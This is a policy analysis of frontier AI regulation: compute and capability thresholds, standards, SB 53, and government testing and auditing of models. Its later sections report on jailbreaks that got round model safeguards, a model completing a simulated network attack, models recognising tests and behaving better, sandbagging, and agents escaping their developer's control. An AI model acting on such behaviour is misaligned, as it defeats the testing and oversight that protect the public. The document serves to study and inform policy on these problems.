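California's rule is simpler than the EU's, and a developer can apply it without asking anyone. It is also harder to correct, because only the legislature can change the definitions, though the California Department of Technology recommends changes every year. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

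The 10^26 threshold had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and in SB 1047, an earlier California bill. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also uses it.

### The "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses capability instead. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no figure for compute or revenue. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the government sets through a classified benchmarking process. The designation brings the model into a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to it.

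Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop the benchmark, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. The director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, sets the threshold after consulting CISA's director and others. The order does not separately name anyone to rule on individual models, though De Mooy assumes the NSA director also does this.

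The order makes cyber capability a factor in whether a model is covered, but sets no threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that it leaves the definition to a process due to finish by 1 August. In early August, De Mooy reported that the White House intended to keep the resulting framework secret.

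Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered while it is still in development, and the agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate". This is in effect an advance ruling, like the one a taxpayer may request before a complicated transaction. But the order sets no deadline for an answer and creates no right that a developer could enforce in court. There is also nothing to test until the developer has at least an early version of the model, and by then the developer has already spent much of the money.

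### How thresholds fail

The three sets of rules cover different models, as four invented examples show. All four are general-purpose models that their developers offer in both Europe and California.

| Invented model | EU AI Act | California | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10^25 operations; revenue $2 billion; poor at hacking | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered | Probably not covered |
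| 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $50 million; poor at hacking | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with lighter duties | Probably not covered |
| 5 × 10^24 operations; revenue $50 million; excellent at hacking | Not presumed, but the Commission could designate it | Not covered | Probably covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $2 billion; excellent at hacking | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with all duties | Probably covered |

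The third model is the most worrying, and compute thresholds are likely to miss more models like it. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so models just under a fixed threshold become more capable each year, which is a reason to lower it.

Growth in training compute is also a reason to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, frontier models use about ten times as much compute every year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore soon covers many models that are no longer among the most advanced, and officials may not have time to examine them all.

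Which way to move the threshold depends on its purpose. A government that wants to cover every model able to help with a cyberattack should lower it as training becomes more efficient. A government that wants to study the newest models to see what is coming should raise it as the frontier advances. Erben and colleagues prefer the second purpose. They think compute is best used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. The EU would then no longer presume that the model in the worked example poses systemic risk.

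The Commission has been able to change the threshold since the Act came into force, but it has been slow to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) cited an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to changing it. The Act's first major amendment, in July 2026, left the threshold unchanged.

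A compute threshold can miss capable models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the model in the worked example is the "parent" of one with a tenth as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text. Training the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, but the model may keep much of the parent's ability. The Commission's guidelines count the compute that the parent uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the parent. Adding the parent's training compute would close this gap, but the total still wouldn't measure what the small model can do. Every small model distilled from a large one would exceed the threshold, including those too weak to do any harm.

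Post-training can greatly improve particular skills with relatively little compute, so two models with the same total compute may differ widely in ability, even where the law counts post-training compute, as the EU's does. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve the model's reasoning. They also note that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than performance on any single one. This is a serious weakness if the concern is one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software.

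A model's ability also depends partly on compute used after training. OpenAI's o1 and later "reasoning" models do better on hard problems when they work through them at length before answering. A user with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model than its training compute would suggest. Capability tests will also underestimate a model if the tester gives it too little time.

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies the heaviest duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up with few customers can train a very large model, and a small company that publishes its model's weights can do more lasting damage than a large one that keeps them on its servers. California's rule reduces this problem by applying some of its duties to small frontier developers, but it does not cover a small developer whose model is capable but took less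 than 10^26 operations to train.

Capability is closest to what governments are worried about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. One difficulty is that tests saturate as models improve, with nearly all models eventually scoring close to the maximum. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argues against relying fully on benchmarks in law because they saturate and are replaced quickly. It favours using compute for now, with a capability test as an alternative.

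Saturation is a bigger problem for thresholds that compare models with each other than for fixed ones. If the NSA decides that a certain score means a model can break into well-defended networks, the score still means that when every new model reaches it, though the agency has more models to deal with. The EU's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a saturated test can't be used to tell those models apart.

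Capability thresholds also miss models whose dangerous abilities are not among those tested. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the American order. The scheme is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Compute is still useful because it is the only one of the three measures that both relates to a model's likely abilities and is available before training. De Mooy would keep using it to select which models officials look at, and would add capability tests, checks for significant changes after training, and attention to how widely a developer releases the model. The EU already has part of this arrangement, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. How well this works will depend on whether the Commission hears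 about such models in time.

### Published and secret thresholds

De Mooy objects to the American scheme mainly because developers cannot see the threshold. She thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the model. She also argues that a company cannot meaningfully challenge a decision it does not understand. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect, because outsiders cannot compare how the government has treated two similar models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a similar worry in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He thinks officials could use the order's early-access provision against companies in conflict with the administration.

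She cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government has published technical thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, so that exporters know their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI by publishing the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review.

Unlike an exporter, who can count the bits in an encryption key, a developer cannot score its own model on a test it has never seen. It would therefore learn almost nothing from a published pass mark.

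If the test were published as well, developers could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. Publishing a good test of offensive hacking might also reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. De Mooy herself accepts that some technical detail should stay classified.

Gaming is a bigger danger for capability tests than for compute thresholds. A developer that stays under 10^25 operations to avoid regulation usually gives up some capability, so the threshold still has an effect. But a developer that trains its model to do badly on a known hacking test may give up very little, because the ability can remain in the model and a user can bring it out later. The government therefore has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide which capabilities it is worried about.

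Secrecy also lets officials move the threshold quickly when models change. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) discuss the same trade-off for safety requirements in *From Principles to Rules*. Specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. General principles adapt better but are less predictable. For frontier AI they recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, partly because they assume that large developers can cope with some uncertainty. That argument supports a flexible threshold but not a secret one, because a published principle, such as "models that can attack well-defended networks without human help", would also be flexible and would give developers at least some idea of what to expect.

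Because the American scheme is voluntary, a developer that wrongly assumes its model is not covered has formally broken no rule. But De Mooy thinks companies have been cooperating because resistance would probably hurt them more, and if she is right, they need to know where the threshold is almost as much as they would under a binding law. She proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, alongside classified tests. This would meet much of that need, because a developer above the screen would know to expect a review, though not how it would turn out. A screen based on compute alone would miss a small model that is excellent at hacking, so the government would still need a way to call in models below it.

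## Writing technical standards

Legislators usually leave open the details of what AI developers must do to comply with a law. The EU AI Act, for example, doesn't specify which tests to run on models with systemic risk or what level of risk is acceptable. Technical standards supply such details. Most are voluntary, and their influence depends on the laws, contracts and courts that refer to them.

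### Processes, test methods and outcomes

A management standard describes how a company should organise its work, including who is responsible for a risk and how often they review it. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An outside certifier can check a company against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had passed. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working system for managing risk, but only weak evidence that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may do.

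A test-method standard describes how to measure something, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. In January 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result, but does not set an acceptable score.

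In 2024 the Chinese committee TC260 published an outcome standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which requires a service to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. The service must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything. These limits mainly concern prohibited content. A similar limit for help with biological weapons would be much harder to write, because experts would first have to agree on a test that predicts real danger.

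### From proposal to published text

ISO and the IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that SC 42 relies on its members to propose standards, which they do in response to market needs. The other members decide whether to take up each proposal. Experts then write a draft, and national delegations comment and vote on it, with one vote each. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if 30 delegations vote, eight can block it.

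ISO estimates that developing a standard usually takes about three years. At the growth rate Erben and colleagues measured, the compute used to train notable models would increase 64- to 125-fold in that time. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start earlier. ISO and the IEC earn royalties from their standards and keep most standards behind a paywall, so the people a standard affects may have to pay to read it.

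The slow process makes a text more likely to be acceptable in the many countries that approve it, and it suits subjects such as terminology, which do not change with every new model. By 2024 SC 42 had published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but little specifically about frontier models.

NIST works faster because it doesn't put its drafts to a vote. Its staff write a draft, invite public comments, revise the text and publish it for free. The AI Risk Management Framework took about 18 months, from the first request for comments in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so its work can change with the administration. In June 2025 the department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI, and the next month the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate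 change from the framework.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Legislators can refer to a standard in a statute, even if it was not written as law. A California law of September 2026 will require everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors must file an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO and NIST.

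European law often uses a presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard in support of a law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This makes it a "harmonised standard", and the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers. A company may choose another method but must then prove that the method is good enough. Most companies therefore prefer the standard, although it remains formally voluntary.

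California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, applies a narrower version of this to incident reporting. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. California treats the developer as compliant if it follows the document and as violating state law if it doesn't. Federal guidance that isn't binding under federal law could therefore become binding on a developer under California law.

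A buyer can also write a standard into a contract. A government department might buy only from developers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier's duty then comes from the contract, and a supplier that breaks it usually pays damages or loses the business.

Standards also matter in negligence law, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can treat a standard as evidence of what careful companies do. But following common practice is not always enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. A frontier developer that followed every industry standard could also be held liable if the whole industry had neglected an obvious precaution.

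### Europe's code of practice

In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the coming AI Act. The request covered high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The bodies missed their deadline of April 2025. The duties for general-purpose models were due to start that August with no harmonised standard to explain them.

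The Act provides for a code of practice to fill this gap. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. About 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, could comment on successive drafts but did not vote on the final text. Work began in September 2024, and the experts delivered the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline but much sooner than a formal standard would normally have been ready. The Commission and a board of member states judged it adequate three weeks later.

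The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The company still proposes the level of risk it considers acceptable, but must justify that level to an authority.

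Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but they do not get the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would provide. The code is therefore legally weaker than a formal standard, though in practice it serves much the same purpose.

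### SB 53 and standards written by developers

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal deployment. A California Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Two developers could therefore comply while taking very different precautions.

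The table compares this arrangement with the other routes.

| Text | Who writes it | Who approves it | Legal effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | Experts from national delegations | National standards bodies, by vote | None until a law, contract or court relies on it | The committee |
| NIST guidance | NIST staff, after public comment | NIST | None until a law, contract or court relies on it | NIST, under the current administration |
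| EU harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC committees | National standards bodies, by vote; the Commission then publishes the reference | Presumption of conformity | The committee, with a new reference from the Commission |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with about 1,000 participants | The Commission and a board of member states | Signatories can use it to show compliance | The AI Office, through a review |
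| SB 53 framework | The developer | Nobody | The state can penalise the developer for breaking it | The developer, which must publish its reasons |

The penalty for violating a framework is up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million by definition, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue. The law may also discourage ambitious commitments, because a developer that promises to test every model for 30 days violates its framework if it tests one for only 29, while it could nearly always defend a promise of "appropriate" testing.

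The argument for letting developers write the rules is that nobody yet knows the right ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and the legislature cited the report in SB 53. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, SB 53 is meant to ease the choice between regulating too early and too late by producing evidence. Developers choose their own precautions and publish their reasons, and public bodies check the claims.

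The first year of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, suggests that the first half of this plan has gone further than the second. Developers have to publish frameworks and reports, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. But Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as an open question. Before the law took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

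The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack apparently injured nobody. It could still have been reportable under a fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and took place outside a test designed to provoke it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor asked for proposals to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition.

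In August, OpenAI also called for California law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other companies' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Outsiders still cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until January 2027. The published frameworks show what developers promised, but are much less useful for checking whether they kept those promises. California alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but the heading of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the unfair competition and nuisance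 statutes, not SB 53. The state's main case about broken safety promises therefore does not obviously depend on the law that makes such promises enforceable.

### When the developer changes the standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how far a developer can change a standard it wrote for itself. The first version, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities and committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Other developers later adopted similar frameworks.

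Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the frontier still advances, and the least careful companies may set the pace. Some commitments from 2023 also assumed that tests would clearly show when a model had become dangerous, but often they have not. A developer that could never revise its policy could not correct such mistakes.

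But the pledge to pause mattered most in the situation for which Anthropic has now withdrawn it, when safeguards are inadequate and competitors are close behind. A promise gives the public little protection if a company can withdraw it when keeping it would hurt the business. Any standard that a company writes for itself has this problem, even if the company was sincere at the start. One company's decision does not prove that others would do the same, though they face the same competition.

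SB 53 would not have prevented the rewrite, because the state cannot reject a change to a developer's framework. The law only requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The policy may also not be the text that California enforces, because Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. The European code also lets a developer revise its framework, but the developer must explain the changes to the AI Office, which can object that the new measures no longer satisfy the Act. A company with an ISO certificate cannot change the standard, and it loses the certificate if it stops following it.

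### Broad principles or detailed rules

Whoever writes a standard has to decide how specific to make it. Schuett and colleagues give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. A rule might instead require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. They see principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and think different requirements can belong at different points on it.

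They prefer starting with principles because they assume that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. They think regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They concede that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

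A benchmark written into law would soon be of little use to a regulator, because models come to score near the maximum and developers can train for the test. Some subjects are more ready for standards than others. NIST's 2024 plan for AI standards listed incident response plans and shared testing practices as ready for standardisation, and methods for explaining a model's internal workings as needing more research. Detailed rules about incident response could therefore come well before detailed rules about explaining how a model works internally.

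Weak regulators are a reason to prefer specific rules to principles. To enforce a principle, an official has to know enough about a model to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. Otherwise, the developer is left to judge itself. California's attorney general says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. An official in that position can hardly judge whether a company's test environment was secure enough, but can easily check whether a report arrived within 48 hours.

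Schuett and colleagues are aware of this, so they pair principles with close supervision and want regulators to build up their capacity urgently. But a legislature can adopt the principles quickly and cheaply, while the supervision takes years and costs money. With SB 53, California came close to adopting principles without the supervision. The law's framework duty is broad, and the state passed its laws on independent verifiers and auditors only a year later.

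Rules can fail too. The incident definition in SB 53 was specific and easy to apply, but its drafters had not anticipated the accidents that occurred. A sensible division would use rules for matters that officials can check without judging the technology, such as deadlines, record-keeping and access for assessors, and principles for the choice of safeguards. California may be moving this way. In November 2026 an expert group recommended cutting the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours and setting state standards for safety, security and transparency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

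### Industry influence and expert knowledge

Companies strongly influence standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* describes most standards bodies as "industry-led and consensus-driven". Large companies can pay engineers to attend meetings that go on for years, which small charities usually cannot do. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, reported that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI Act's standards came from companies or consultancies.

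Companies also influence standards that legislatures write. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared state bills in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found that modest bills that matched industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. The reason could be lobbying or legislators' reluctance to impose requirements that nobody has tried, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

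Many of the independent experts also have links to developers. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps to administer SB 53. The report discloses these moves, and they are not evidence that it is biased. They do show that few people have the necessary knowledge and that many different employers want to hire them.

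Defenders of the developers reply that a standards body without developers would write bad standards, because only developers have seen their newest models fail and they know which precautions are practical. Singer and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Excluding the companies might well produce requirements that are expensive and useless.

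However, this argument supports consulting developers more than it supports letting them decide. Knowing how a safeguard works does not qualify a company to decide how much risk the public should bear. Developers' knowledge of their own systems also has limits. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Government institutes that test models have some of the same expertise and do not sell the models.

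California's expert group has proposed that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed private verifiers would turn those standards into test procedures. The plan has no legal force unless the legislature adopts it.

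The plan would reduce developers' influence over the general requirements but let verifiers make many of the detailed choices, such as which tests to run and how many attempts a model gets. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of the verification laws, has asked countries and companies such as Anthropic and Google to set up standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If verifiers take their procedures from those committees, developers could regain much of their influence over the details. To prevent this, the state would need staff who understand the procedures well enough to reject weak ones.

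## Testing models and auditing developers

People often use "audit" for two different things. An evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do or tends to do. An audit, in the strict sense, examines a company to find out whether it does what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. A developer might run every test it promised, guard its weights well and report every incident on time, but still have a model that can break into a bank's computers. Another might ignore its own safety framework while building a model too weak to hurt anyone.

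| Step | Evaluating a model | Auditing a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off | Records, internal systems and staff |
| Work | Set tasks and score the model's attempts | Compare what the company did with what it had to do |
| Finding | How well or how often the model did something, under stated conditions | Compliance, or a list of deficiencies |
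| Who receives it | The developer, and the government if a state institute ran the test | The developer, and a regulator if the law says so |
| After a bad result | New safeguards, a delay, or nothing | Corrections, a penalty, or nothing |

Testing and auditing overlap when a developer commits to an evaluation in its safety framework. An auditor can check that the developer ran the test and acted on the result, but needs an evaluator's skills to judge whether the test could have detected the danger. An auditor without those skills can pass a developer that ran a poor test.

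### How governments test models

Britain's AI Security Institute gets access to a model by agreement with its developer, sometimes to a version without some of its safeguards. Its staff test the model on tasks such as answering expert-written questions, solving programming problems and breaking into simulated networks. They connect the model to tools, because a model that can only chat cannot carry out an attack, and they repeat the tasks because a model's performance varies between attempts.

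In April 2026 the institute published its test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Staff used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. They estimated that the attack would take a human professional about 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it try ten times. It completed the attack three times and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. No model had completed the attack before, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

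The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. With three successes in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. A run of failures is even easier to misread, as proof that the model can't do the task. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and a criminal can try hundreds of times.

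The Mythos test measured what the model could do when told to attack, not whether safeguards would stop a malicious customer. The British and American institutes examined safeguards in a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. With the safeguards on, the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. A test result is hard to interpret without knowing whether safeguards were on, because testing with them on better shows what a customer could do, and testing with them off better shows what someone who stole the weights could do.

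The American institute, now called CAISI, has also relied on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI were to give it major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of tests. CAISI does not need an agreement to test models with published weights, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison.

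Such publications may have stopped. Days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, his administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments, according to De Mooy. She points out that companies could still say their models had completed the government's review. Customers might take that as a pass, although the government has published no standard that a model could pass or fail. She proposes yearly public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These statistics would not reveal test questions.

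A detailed report on a successful attack could help someone repeat it, so there are security reasons to withhold some results. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the government's files could become a target. But these reasons apply more to technical details than to the outcome of a review.

When a test reveals a problem, the British institute can only report it to the developer and suggest improvements. The developer then decides whether to retrain the model, add safeguards or release it anyway.

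### When a model recognises a test

Several experiments support the warning by Bengio and colleagues that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Given one test and one real conversation, a model with that score would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time.

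Models may behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

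A simple calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *b* of situations that it believes are real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *r* of tests. The testers will then observe:

observed rate = b × (1 − r)

If a model misbehaves 5 per cent of the time in real use, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those, testers see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests, a fifth of the real rate. They could correct the figure if they knew how often the model recognised tests, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

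Test recognition affects some certificates more than others. It can directly undermine a certificate that a model does not deceive its users or try to escape, because the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Findings that a model has an ability are more reliable, since a model can't complete a 32-step attack without being able to carry one out. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or it may have deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Regulators should therefore trust a test that finds a dangerous ability more than one that finds none.

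Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building tests from real conversations, or they can look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests. This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers working through an API do not have. Developers can also monitor the model in real use, but that evidence comes only after deployment.

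Testing is still useful despite these limits. A driving test shows whether learners can park, even though they know they are being tested. But a certificate for a frontier model should at least state which version the testers examined, when, with what access, and how they checked whether the model recognised the tests.

### What an auditor checks

A developer's published policy states what the developer intends to do. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), regulators are moving from asking companies to document how they manage AI risk towards asking them to demonstrate that their risk management processes work as intended.

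Suppose a developer promises in its framework that only 50 named employees can reach a model's weights. An auditor would ask for the list and the storage system's access log, compare the two for a sample of dates, and ask the security team to explain any access by someone not on the list. Much of this requires little knowledge of AI, but the auditor needs access to internal records.

California's AB 1405, one of the two verification laws the state passed in September 2026, requires an auditor to report the scope of the audit, its results and the evidence for them, and whether the developer followed its own safety protocols, if that is within the scope (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor must also describe measures to fix each deficiency, where appropriate, and disclose what it did not assess and any important gaps in its access.

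That last requirement is useful because the law gives auditors no right to demand records. If a developer withholds its access logs, the auditor can note that they are missing but cannot obtain them. The report also goes only to the developer, so it does not alert anyone else to the missing logs.

### Who chooses, pays and reads

In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised the White House security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The newer arrangements fill some of these gaps.

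SB 813, California's other verification law, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how to apply, what qualifications it wants and when it would suspend an organisation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets an organisation accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. They must report their methods and funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but the law doesn't require them to report what they found at any developer.

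Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to take part. Under the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This could have encouraged developers to shop around for the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the losses if a certifier was careless. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

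The legislature also dropped a plan for a state commission to write standards for auditors to apply. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the standards would have had two levels, one for meeting California's legal requirements and another for going well beyond them. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards when it chooses auditors, so two approved organisations could use different tests and disagree about the same model.

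AB 1405 covers a wider group. From January 2029, everyone who audits compliance with the state's AI requirements must register with the same agency. Registration is not an endorsement. If auditors break the rules, the agency can remove them after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Like SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit.

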